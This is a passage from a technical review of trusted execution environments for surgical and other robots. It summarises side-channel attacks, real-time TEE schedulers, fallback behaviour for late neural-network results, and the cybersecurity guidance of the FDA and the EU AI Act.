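O'Flynn and Dewar also showed that an attacker can sometimes measure a chip's power use without physical access. Software in the normal world of a SAML11, another chip that Saß and colleagues later glitched, used the chip's own analogue-to-digital converter to measure the power used by secure code. The attack needed 160 million measurements.

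Another leak comes from the memory bus. *Hand Me Your Secret MCU* (Pinto, 2023) presents an attack in which a device that copies data without the processor competes with secure code for the bus. The resulting delays show when the secure code used memory. According to Computing's *Arm*, ARM replied that this was not a failure of TrustZone-M's protection, because the attack works on any code whose path depends on a secret.

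In *M-Step*, Rodrigues, Bognar and colleagues (2026) used timer interrupts to pause secure code after almost every instruction. They found previously unknown leaks in Mbed TLS, a widely used encryption library, and recovered complete RSA keys from a single run. Their *USENIX Security ’26 Artifact Appendix* (2026) specifies the same board model and secure firmware as VECODI.

VECODI turns interrupts off while the network runs, which prevents this attack on the network. But it appears to turn them back on before signing the proof, so malware might be able to step through the signature calculation. VECODI uses a different kind of signature from RSA, and Rodrigues and colleagues did not demonstrate an attack on it.

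Developers can search for some of these leaks automatically. Pouyanrad and Mühlberg built a tool for the MSP430, an older type of microcontroller. It follows secret values through a compiled program and reports where they affect its timing. It also looks for leaks through interrupt delays. A processor usually finishes its current instruction before it handles an interrupt, so a longer wait can reveal that it was doing a slow division rather than a quick addition. In 2024, they and Fritz Alder published an automated analysis for TrustZone-M programs. When a tool finds a leak, the developer can replace that part of the program with constant-time code.

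### Proofs in medical records and accident inquiries

After an accident, an investigator could use a proof to confirm that a particular device ran a particular network and produced the recorded result. If the signing key was still secret, the proof would rule out later changes to the record by the hospital, the manufacturer or malware.

An inquiry would still need a separate clock to show when in the operation the result appeared, because VECODI's record contains no time of day. The counter puts results in order, but a missing number doesn't prove that someone deleted a record, because users can skip numbers. Malware can also delete records or prevent them from being sent. *TRACES* (2024) addresses a related problem with a TrustZone-M system that enforces delivery of the program's execution log to a remote party.

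The missing sensor data would be a larger problem. Leaving it out protects the patient's privacy, but investigators could not examine the network's input. To support such inquiries, a hospital would have to store the data separately, with its own signature.

Even a complete record would not show that the result was correct. If a network misclassifies an artery as a vein, the device will still sign the result. The proof also does not cover anything after the microcontroller's output, so it cannot show whether the robot or the surgeon acted on the result.

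## Robot control software in enclaves and the problem of deadlines

Staffa, Mazzeo and Sgaglione (2018), in *Hardening ROS via Hardware-assisted Trusted Execution Environment*, proposed using secure enclaves to protect humanoid robots that run ROS. These robots work near people in education, entertainment and care, so an attacker who took over their commands could injure someone. The researchers argued that enclaves could cope with most possible attacks, and urged developers to plan for them when designing the robot.

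Robot software has to finish its work on time, and the usual TEEs do not guarantee that it will. Habeeb and Chen (2026) report in *Ringmaster* that it is difficult to find deployed machines that use a TEE to keep time-critical software running. In the deployed systems they know of, TEEs mostly handle secure boot and cryptography.

### The "enclaves" in ROS 2

*SROS2* (Mayoral-Vilches, White and colleagues, 2022) defines a ROS 2 enclave as a group of robot software resources that share the same certificate authorities and security perimeter. This kind of enclave is a security feature of ROS 2, not hardware. The paper's tools give each enclave a pair of keys, a signed certificate and a file of permissions. ROS 2's communication layer uses these to authenticate programs and encrypt their messages. A developer can create one enclave for a whole robot or several for different parts of it.

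The tools store the keys and permissions as files in an ordinary directory, and the programs run in ordinary memory. Malware that controls Linux can therefore read the files and the memory. The 2026 attack on the Franka Emika arm succeeded with these security features turned on. A manufacturer's statement that its software runs in ROS 2 enclaves is not evidence that the robot has a TEE.

### How a protected program misses a deadline

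A deadline is the latest time at which a result is still useful. In a 1 kHz control loop, each cycle's deadline is the start of the next cycle. A TEE only has to stop other software from reading its memory to keep data secret, but to meet a deadline it also needs processor time and new sensor data at the right moment. In most designs, the normal world supplies both.

Malware in the normal world can kill the protected program, but Habeeb and Chen also describe less obvious attacks. For example, malware can slow down paging in an SGX enclave. It can also delay the operating system's answer when the program asks to read a file or a network message, and the program usually waits for that answer. Encryption does not reveal such delays, because the data that finally arrive are genuine.

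Habeeb and Chen doubt that SGX will ever guarantee timing, because it relies on the untrusted operating system for scheduling and page management. TrustZone is a better starting point. On a suitable chip, the secure world can have its own devices and a timer that can interrupt Linux, but the trusted operating system has to be designed to use them.

### RT-TEE's scheduler and drivers

*RT-TEE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents a TrustZone system that guarantees processor time and device access even when an attacker controls Linux. The system needs three hardware features: isolation that covers devices as well as memory, a secure timer, and a clock that nobody can alter. When the timer goes off, the processor leaves Linux and returns to trusted code, which decides what runs next.

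The scheduler has two layers. The top layer divides processor time between the normal and secure worlds, and a second scheduler in each world divides that world's share among its tasks. Linux's scheduler can stay outside the trusted computing base because it controls only Linux's share. For example, if the top layer reserves 0.4 ms of every millisecond for the secure world, a compromised Linux can waste only the other 0.6 ms. Designers can calculate beforehand whether all the protected tasks will meet their deadlines, provided they know each task's longest running time.

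RT-TEE also controls access to devices. One monitor checks the device addresses and settings in each request. Another limits how long an ordinary task can occupy a device, so that it cannot delay an urgent protected task.

RT-TEE keeps full device drivers out of the secure world by recording the messages that pass between the processor and a device during normal use, then replaying them when a protected task needs the device. This works because control software tends to repeat the same few exchanges. The method probably suits a joint sensor better than a camera or GPU, whose drivers branch more on run-time conditions.

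The team built versions for larger ARM processors and for microcontrollers. They tested a rover and a plane in simulation, and a quadcopter both in simulation and in flight.

In *Demo*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) simulated an attack on a drone. The attacker controlled the normal world and halved the processor's frequency while the drone was working out its position. With ordinary OP-TEE, the drone's position error exceeded 3 metres on part of the route, enough for it to crash into factory machinery. RT-TEE blocked the frequency change while critical tasks were running, and the error stayed small.

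The same attack could disrupt a surgical robot's joint loop. If each cycle normally takes 0.6 ms to compute, it would take about 1.2 ms at half speed and miss its 1 ms deadline. But the demonstration measured position error rather than missed deadlines, so it does not show whether RT-TEE could reliably keep a loop this fast on time.

In *FC-TEE* (2025), Lu, Xi and colleagues built a lighter TEE for low-cost drones and tested it on a real quadcopter. They report an average additional overhead of 2.7%.

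### Using Linux without waiting for it

Systems that guarantee timing usually offer protected programs few services. A robot's software may need to store logs or receive instructions over a network, but adding the code for this to the secure world would enlarge the trusted computing base. Habeeb and Chen's system, Ringmaster, lets a program in the secure world request these services from Linux without waiting. The program puts its request in a shared queue, continues running, and checks for the result later. If Linux never responds, the program can still use the devices that the secure world controls.

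The researchers tested Ringmaster on a Raspberry Pi 4 drone that planned its route and used a laser sensor to avoid obstacles. When the planner ran as an ordinary Linux program, an attacker could stop the drone from avoiding an obstacle by killing the planner. With Ringmaster, the researchers could not make the drone hit the obstacle, even by crashing Linux.

Most requests to Linux took only slightly longer through Ringmaster, but the slowest took much longer. A read took 3.0 microseconds on average, compared with 1.6 for an ordinary program, and the longest read took 585 microseconds, compared with 84. A 1 ms control loop that waited for the slowest read would lose more than half its cycle, so the loop should never wait for Linux.

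Ringmaster's trusted operating system has about 28,000 lines of code, compared with nearly 40 million in Linux. However, Habeeb and Chen leave competition for caches and memory to other research, so malware could still slow a protected program by using memory heavily, even though it could not take away the program's processor time.

### Protecting the sensor's path

A program that runs on time still needs genuine sensor data. *Fortress* (Yuhala, Ménétrey and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to bring device data into TrustZone without letting Linux read or change it.

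1. During secure boot, trusted firmware reserves the device's control registers and data buffers for the secure world.
2. A small part of the driver, inside the trusted operating system, reads the data. The rest of the driver stays in Linux.
3. The trusted operating system copies the data to a protected program.
4. The program encrypts the data or removes sensitive parts before sending anything to Linux or the cloud.

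The team built this for audio devices. A surgical robot could use the same method for its camera, with the neural network as the protected program, which would stop malware from replacing frames before they reached the network. But camera drivers are usually more complicated than audio drivers, and video needs much larger buffers, so the audio tests do not show that the method would be practical for endoscope video.

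Fortress also does not address denial of service. An attacker could shut the system down, and the network would receive no frames. Protecting both the content and the timing of the data would require combining Fortress with a scheduler like RT-TEE's.

### Monitoring the software outside the TEE

Some of a robot's software will probably always run outside the TEE. RV-TEE, the monitoring system in *Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing*, checks that such software calls functions in the expected order and can look for secret data leaving the system. On a robot, a developer might add a rule that a new target for the instrument must arrive at least every 33 ms.

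The monitor runs outside the TEE, which keeps the protected code small but exposes the monitor to attack. A Linux container protects it from malware that lacks administrator rights. Against malware with full control, RV-TEE can only make tampering with the logs detectable, using random keys from a separate security module. Investigators could trust the log up to the moment the attacker took control, but the monitor might fail to stop the robot after that.

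The timing tests used a chat program. In one scenario, monitoring inside a container raised the total time from 13.034 to 13.040 seconds. The relative increase is small partly because the program spent much of its time waiting during artificial pauses that imitated a person typing. If the extra 6 ms came all at once on a robot, a 1 ms control loop would miss several cycles. The team had not yet tested RV-TEE on ROS.

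### Neural networks with deadlines

A neural network makes scheduling harder because it can occupy the processor for a long time. *DeepTrustRT* (Babar and Hasan, 2024) studied this on a Raspberry Pi 3 with OP-TEE. It treated protected inference as uninterruptible, so a more urgent task had to wait for inference to finish.

The networks were too large for the secure memory, so the simplest approach was to run them one layer at a time. Babar and Hasan measured about 20 ms to set up and close an OP-TEE session, so a 16-layer network with one session per layer has about 320 ms of session overhead. They instead put as many layers as possible into each session, including layers from different networks. If the 16 layers fit into two sessions, the overhead falls to about 40 ms.

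Both approaches were tested with ArduPilot, an open-source drone autopilot, with two object-detection networks added to its 18 existing tasks. Running the networks one layer at a time made two tasks miss their deadlines, while grouping the layers let every task finish on time.

Opening a session accounted for 18 of the 20 ms, and sending a command to an open session took only 0.28 ms. A robot that runs the same network throughout an operation could probably keep one session open and avoid most of this overhead. It would still have to load and decrypt any weights that did not fit in secure memory.

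Grouping layers also creates longer periods that nothing can interrupt, which is a drawback for a fast control loop. The tasks in Babar and Hasan's simulations repeated every 50 to 100 ms, so they could wait much longer than a loop that repeats every millisecond.

### A 1 ms loop and a 20 ms inference on one core

In an illustrative example, a control loop in Linux runs every 1 ms and needs 0.2 ms of processor time. A neural network in the secure world needs 20 ms per camera frame on the same core, and switching to the secure world and back takes 0.05 ms.

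If the inference starts just after a control cycle and cannot be interrupted, it occupies the core from 0.2 ms to 20.25 ms, and the next 19 control cycles miss their deadlines. The motors receive no new commands during that time. An instrument moving at 50 mm per second would travel about 1 mm, the error limit in the Raven II studies.

A designer can fix this by splitting the inference into 0.7 ms slices. Each millisecond then contains 0.2 ms of control, 0.05 ms of switching and 0.7 ms of inference, with 0.05 ms to spare. The inference needs 29 slices, one per millisecond, so it finishes in about 29 ms, before the next frame at 33 ms.

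The time each switch takes matters much more when there are many slices. The last row of the table uses the 0.28 ms that Babar and Hasan measured for a command, which leaves only 0.47 ms per slice.

| Schedule | Slices | Total switching time | Inference finishes after | Control cycles missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninterruptible inference | 1 | 0.05 ms | 20 ms | 19 |
| Slices with 0.05 ms per round trip | 29 | 1.45 ms | 29 ms | 0 |
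| Slices with 0.28 ms per round trip | 43 | 12 ms | 43 ms | 0 |

With the slower switches, the control loop still meets its deadlines, but the network can no longer process every frame. A new session for each slice would be impossible, because the session alone would take 20 times as long as a control cycle.

A single layer can take longer than 0.7 ms, so the slices would have to end partway through layers. A secure timer could interrupt the inference at any point and save its state, which would be easier than dividing the network by hand. If the chip has several cores, the simplest solution is to give the control loop its own core. The loop and the inference would still compete for memory, so the manufacturer would have to measure the loop's slowest cycles while the network runs.

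*Resolving Conflicts Between RTOS Timekeeping and Uninterruptable Trusted Computing* explains that a microcontroller's operating system clock also falls behind when trusted code blocks interrupts, because the hardware keeps only one missed timer interrupt pending. With a 1 ms timer, a 20 ms inference would block 20 interrupts and the operating system would lose 19 of them, leaving its clock 19 ms behind. In tests on a Cortex-M33, the operating system lost 202 to 238 ms during a check of 256 KB of memory and about 2.9 seconds during the installation of a 128 KB software update.

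The researchers corrected this by having the secure world measure the elapsed time and update the operating system's clock and timers before turning interrupts back on. This improved control of an electric motor in their tests. But it cannot recover control cycles that the robot has missed, so a fast control loop still needs slices or its own core.

Moving the network to a GPU frees the processor core but creates a similar problem there. *Secure and Timely GPU Execution in Cyber-physical Systems* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2023) explains that a GPU normally cannot pause a task once it has started. Malware could submit a long task and delay the network that the robot needs.

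AvaGPU adds points to each GPU program where the program can pause for a more urgent one. It accepts only signed programs, so malware cannot submit a version without these points, and it stops programs that fail to pause. On NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Orin, AvaGPU increased running time by 15.87% on average. With that increase, a neural network that normally takes 25 ms would take about 29 ms and still fit in a 33 ms frame, though its slowest runs might not.

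### When a result is late or missing

No scheduler can guarantee a result if the camera fails or the network's software crashes, so the robot needs a fallback. Wang warns in *My Research* that abruptly stopping a machine can itself be catastrophic. A surgical robot's motors may be supporting an arm, and its instrument may be holding tissue, so cutting the power could do more harm than continuing briefly without the network.

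The right fallback depends on what the network does. If it labels anatomy on the surgeon's screen, the robot should remove the labels and keep showing the plain video. Old labels could be worse than none, because they might mark an artery's previous position. The plain video must therefore reach the screen without passing through the network.

If the network guides an instrument, the control software could keep following the network's last target for a short time when a result is late. At 10 mm per second, an instrument travels 0.33 mm between frames, so a target that is three frames old could be off by 1 mm. A designer might therefore accept one missed result and then slow the arm to a controlled stop with its motors powered, after which the surgeon could take over. The surgeon needs an immediate warning because tissue moves as the patient breathes, so holding still is not always safe.

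The control software can apply such a rule only if it can determine how old each result is. The TEE should sign each result together with its frame number and capture time. Otherwise, malware could deliver a genuine result late, undetected.

The fallback also has to keep working when the network fails. Andersson, Klein and colleagues (2019) propose dividing a task into a complex, untrusted part and a trusted part with its own scheduler. On a robot, the trusted part could send a safe command whenever the network's result was late or invalid. It would need reserved processor time, or a long inference could delay it too.

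A simple trusted check can also limit the damage from wrong results. *Protecting Actuators in Safety-Critical IoT Systems from Control Spoofing Attacks* (2019) describes Contego-TEE, which uses TrustZone to check commands to a robotic vehicle's motors against fixed safety rules. For a surgical arm, such rules could limit speed and keep the instrument out of forbidden regions, but they would not detect a slow movement towards the wrong tissue.

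Attackers could also trigger the fallback, much as forged packets repeatedly stopped the Raven II. If malware delayed every tenth result, an arm that switched automatically between network and surgeon control would be hard to operate. After several failures, the robot should keep network control off until the surgeon turns it back on.

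## What the US regulator asks of surgical-robot makers

Before selling a new surgical robot in the United States, a company normally has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is safe and effective. The agency treats cybersecurity as part of both safety and effectiveness. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), a 60-page guidance issued on 3 February, describes what an application should contain. It mentions trusted execution environments once, in an appendix, as one of the ways to limit the damage after an attacker has broken into a device.

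### Where the guidance mentions TEEs

Under "Resiliency and Recovery", the FDA recommends features that protect critical functions and data "even when the device has been partially compromised". Its examples are process isolation (the operating system's separation of programs), virtualisation and hardware-backed TEEs. A manufacturer could follow this recommendation without using a TEE.

The FDA groups TEEs with features meant to help a device stay available, which is odd because malware that controls Linux can still stop an enclave from running. The FDA also recommends designing devices to handle denial of service and variations in network delay, and specifying how well each component works when it loses contact with the rest of the system. A manufacturer would describe the robot's safe fallback for late or missing inference results in the part of its FDA application that covers these recommendations.

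An SGX enclave contains the damage from a flaw in the protected inference software better than TrustZone's shared secure world does. A manufacturer that chose TrustZone for containment would therefore have more to explain to the regulator.

Elsewhere in the appendix, under both authentication and code integrity, the FDA says that "hardware-based security solutions should be considered and employed when possible". It does not name any particular hardware. A security chip that stores keys, combined with secure boot, might satisfy both recommendations even if the neural network ran as an ordinary Linux program.

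### Recommendations and legal duties

"Should" in FDA guidance means the agency recommends something but does not require it. A manufacturer can use other security controls if it documents how they address the risks.

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, in effect since 29 March 2023, contains the binding rules. It applies to "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to cyber threats. The FDA interprets the internet condition broadly, so a USB port used only for servicing is enough to meet it. A modern surgical robot would almost certainly qualify as a cyber device.

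The manufacturer of a cyber device must:

- submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale, including a procedure for disclosing them;
- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of cybersecurity, and provide updates on a regular cycle, or as soon as possible for critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks;
- provide a software bill of materials, which is an inventory of the device's software components.

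None of these duties requires a TEE, but a manufacturer cannot safely ignore the recommendations, because the FDA considers them when it decides whether to authorise a device. Many devices reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. The FDA gives the example of nursing-station alarm software that lacks the encryption needed against a newly identified threat. If the manufacturer could not provide adequate test data, the agency would probably reject the claim of equivalence.

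A robot maker seems unlikely to fail the regulator's review because its robot lacks an enclave. It would have more trouble justifying the design if malware could change motor commands after the safety check, as it could on the Raven II.

### What the FDA counts as harm

The guidance lists five security objectives without ranking them: authenticity (which includes integrity), authorisation, availability, confidentiality, and secure and timely updates. In practice, the FDA's focus on patient harm gives integrity and availability more weight, because confidentiality matters to the agency mainly where disclosure could injure someone. For example, an attacker could use a stolen login or encryption key to control a device.

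The FDA says the loss of confidential health information generally does not directly affect safety and effectiveness, and refers manufacturers to other laws, such as the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). A trusted execution environment that kept endoscope video private might therefore help a hospital or manufacturer meet its privacy duties but add little to the FDA application.

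The FDA's guidance recommends assuming that an adversary controls the hospital network and can alter, drop and replay packets. The University of Washington team had done much of this to the Raven II in 2015. The guidance also recommends checking that commands and telemetry are authentic. The FDA warns that authentic data may still be invalid, so it recommends checking that values fall within safe limits too. The limit check matters when malware has changed a command before the software signs it.

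### Where model weights fit

The FDA says that business and reputational risks can fall outside its assessment of safety and effectiveness, though it does not discuss model weights. If a rival copies a segmentation network, the manufacturer loses money but the patient is no worse off. Preventing such copying, the main commercial reason for putting a network in a TEE, therefore matters little in an application.

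Integrity is a stronger argument, because the FDA recommends protecting the integrity of any data needed for safe operation, which probably includes the weights. A signature check can detect altered weights when the robot loads them, even if the weights aren't secret. A TEE then adds protection against malware changing the weights in memory.

A manufacturer could also argue that theft of the weights would eventually endanger patients, because an attacker with a copy of the network could calculate which small changes to an image would cause a wrong answer. But the attacker would still need a way to feed the altered image to the robot's network, and malware with that much access might be able to change the network's output directly.

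Two of the FDA's other recommendations would help protect weights, whatever the agency's reason for making them. One is that labelling should tell users how to remove sensitive and proprietary data and software from a device they are retiring. If a hospital followed these instructions before selling a robot, a rival manufacturer that bought it would not get the network.

The FDA also asks that breaking into one device not reveal the keys of others. It advises against storing master keys on devices, which would rule out protecting every robot's neural network with one shared key. Separate keys would stop an attacker from using one robot's key to open files meant for another, but they would not prevent theft of the network, since every robot of the same model runs the same weights. The robot's manufacturer also cannot control keys built into the processor, such as the wrapping key that Gemini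 Lake chips share.

### What an enclave adds to an application

An enclave can reduce some risks, but it gives the manufacturer more to document and maintain. The table applies the FDA's general requests to a robot that runs its neural network in an enclave.

| Part of the application | Status for a cyber device | What the enclave would add |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture views | Recommended | The boundary with Linux, and the routes taken by images, results and keys |
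| Software bill of materials | Required | The inference software and the software that supports the enclave, probably including firmware |
| Assessment of known vulnerabilities | Recommended | Published attacks on the TEE |
| Plan for vulnerabilities after sale | Required | A way to follow the processor maker's security notices |
| Updates and patches | Required | Firmware that another company writes |
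| Security testing | Recommended | Malformed inputs sent to the enclave |

The FDA wants architecture views, which are diagrams with explanations, to be detailed enough for an engineer to follow data, code and commands from any part of the system to any other. For each connection, it suggests describing the authentication method, where keys are created and stored, and what happens if the connection breaks.

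For an enclave, the overall view would include the manufacturer's attestation server and any service the processor maker runs. It would also show each camera frame entering and each result leaving through Linux, which would make it clear that the protection ends before the motors.

The FDA asks for a separate view of attacks that could harm several patients at once. A manufacturer might have to explain what would happen if an attacker sent every robot a faulty neural network, or if the attestation server failed and robots could not obtain their model keys. Keeping a sealed key on each robot would help if the server failed.

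The bill of materials would list software such as the Tract inference engine and the Occlum layer used in InferONNX. The FDA recommends giving each component's level of support and the date support ends, which for SGX would be in the early 2030s, possibly before the robot is retired. The FDA also wants a plan for replacing third-party software if support ends. It suggests that manufacturers consider obtaining the source code so they could maintain the software themselves, but a processor maker seems unlikely to share the source code of its security firmware.

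To list known vulnerabilities, a manufacturer would have to follow the research literature as well as search the CVE database, because WireTap and Battering RAM have no CVE numbers.

Section 524B makes the robot's manufacturer responsible for providing patches, even though Intel or Arm may have to fix a flaw first and a board supplier may have to adapt the fix. The FDA recommends measuring how long each patch takes to produce and then to install in devices already in use. The manufacturer controls only part of that time, so its contract with the board supplier would need to specify how quickly firmware updates must arrive and for how many years.

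For devices already on the market, the FDA suggests compensating controls when a design change can't fully fix a flaw. It also recommends tamper-evident seals and restricted access to debugging ports. These precautions would have been useful against the physical attacks on SGX, but a seal only shows that someone has opened the case and would not stop a rival who owned the robot.

If a manufacturer later introduces a new algorithm, the FDA considers the change unlikely to affect cybersecurity as long as the architecture, software structure and connections stay the same. A retrained network in the same enclave might therefore need little new security documentation, although the manufacturer might still have to show that the network works safely. Moving from SGX to TDX would change the architecture and probably require the full set of security documentation.

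The FDA recommends fuzzing (feeding a program malformed or unexpected data) and penetration tests by people sufficiently independent of the developers. Fuzzing suits TEEs because it can find the kind of faulty input checks that caused most of the TrustZone flaws in Cerdeira's collection. The manufacturer would also have to explain how it would detect an intrusion inside the enclave, since antivirus software under Linux could not scan the protected memory.

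### The draft guidance on surgical robots

In September 2026 the FDA published draft guidance specifically on robotically assisted surgical devices. Kelly (2026), in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, reports that the 50-page draft covers system stability, latency, control of the instruments' motion, visualisation, software, wireless technology, cybersecurity, and clinical and training matters. Kelly mentions cybersecurity only as a general topic, so the article does not establish whether the draft asks for hardware isolation.

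The latency criteria could affect the choice of a TEE even if the draft never mentions one. If a neural network running in a TEE processed the endoscope image before it reached the surgeon, the time spent there would add to the delay the manufacturer had to justify.

According to *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), a blog post by the insurance company Medmarc, the draft covers software-controlled robots that a qualified practitioner directly controls or supervises. It excludes autonomous robots and those operated remotely, meaning from a console outside the patient's operating room. The prostate operation performed from 35 miles away in October would therefore fall outside the draft's scope. The FDA says some of the recommendations may still be relevant to the excluded robots.

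A neural network that labels anatomy on an ordinary surgical robot's screen would probably be within scope. A learned policy that moves an instrument while the surgeon watches is harder to classify, because the surgeon is supervising but the movement is at least partly autonomous. The scope matters for security because the robots it excludes depend most on a neural network's output or a remote connection being correct.

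In response, industry and patient groups asked the FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements and align the draft with its other guidance, according to RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*. The two requests may be connected, since the February document already covers cybersecurity for medical devices in general.

The Advanced Medical Technology Association, a trade group, asked for more risk-based and less prescriptive guidance in a letter of 23 November (Struck, 2026, *Advanced Medical Technology Association Urges FDA to Make Robotically Assisted Surgical Device*). Another trade group wanted clearer cybersecurity expectations (Struck, 2026, *Medical Device Manufacturers Association Urges FDA to Make Robotically Assisted Surgical Device*). A more risk-based document would probably leave the choice of hardware to the manufacturer, as the February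 guidance does.

The FDA held a public workshop on the excluded robots on 2 and 3 December. In *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026), the agency said it wanted input from manufacturers, healthcare providers and patients to help it evaluate these devices' benefits and risks. The planned topics included terminology, technical considerations and future policy, according to Medmarc. RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise* reports that the FDA has authorised more than 50 robotic systems so far.

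The agency has also made surgical robots a guidance priority for the 2027 fiscal year, as Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. It could therefore finalize the draft before that year ends in September 2027.

### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. These systems generally include AI in medical devices that need approval from an independent body. Where appropriate, developers must also address adversarial inputs, tampering with training data or pre-trained models, and attacks on confidentiality. The article does not require a TEE, which would help mainly with confidentiality. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems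 to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, so Article 15 should apply to AI in medical devices from then.
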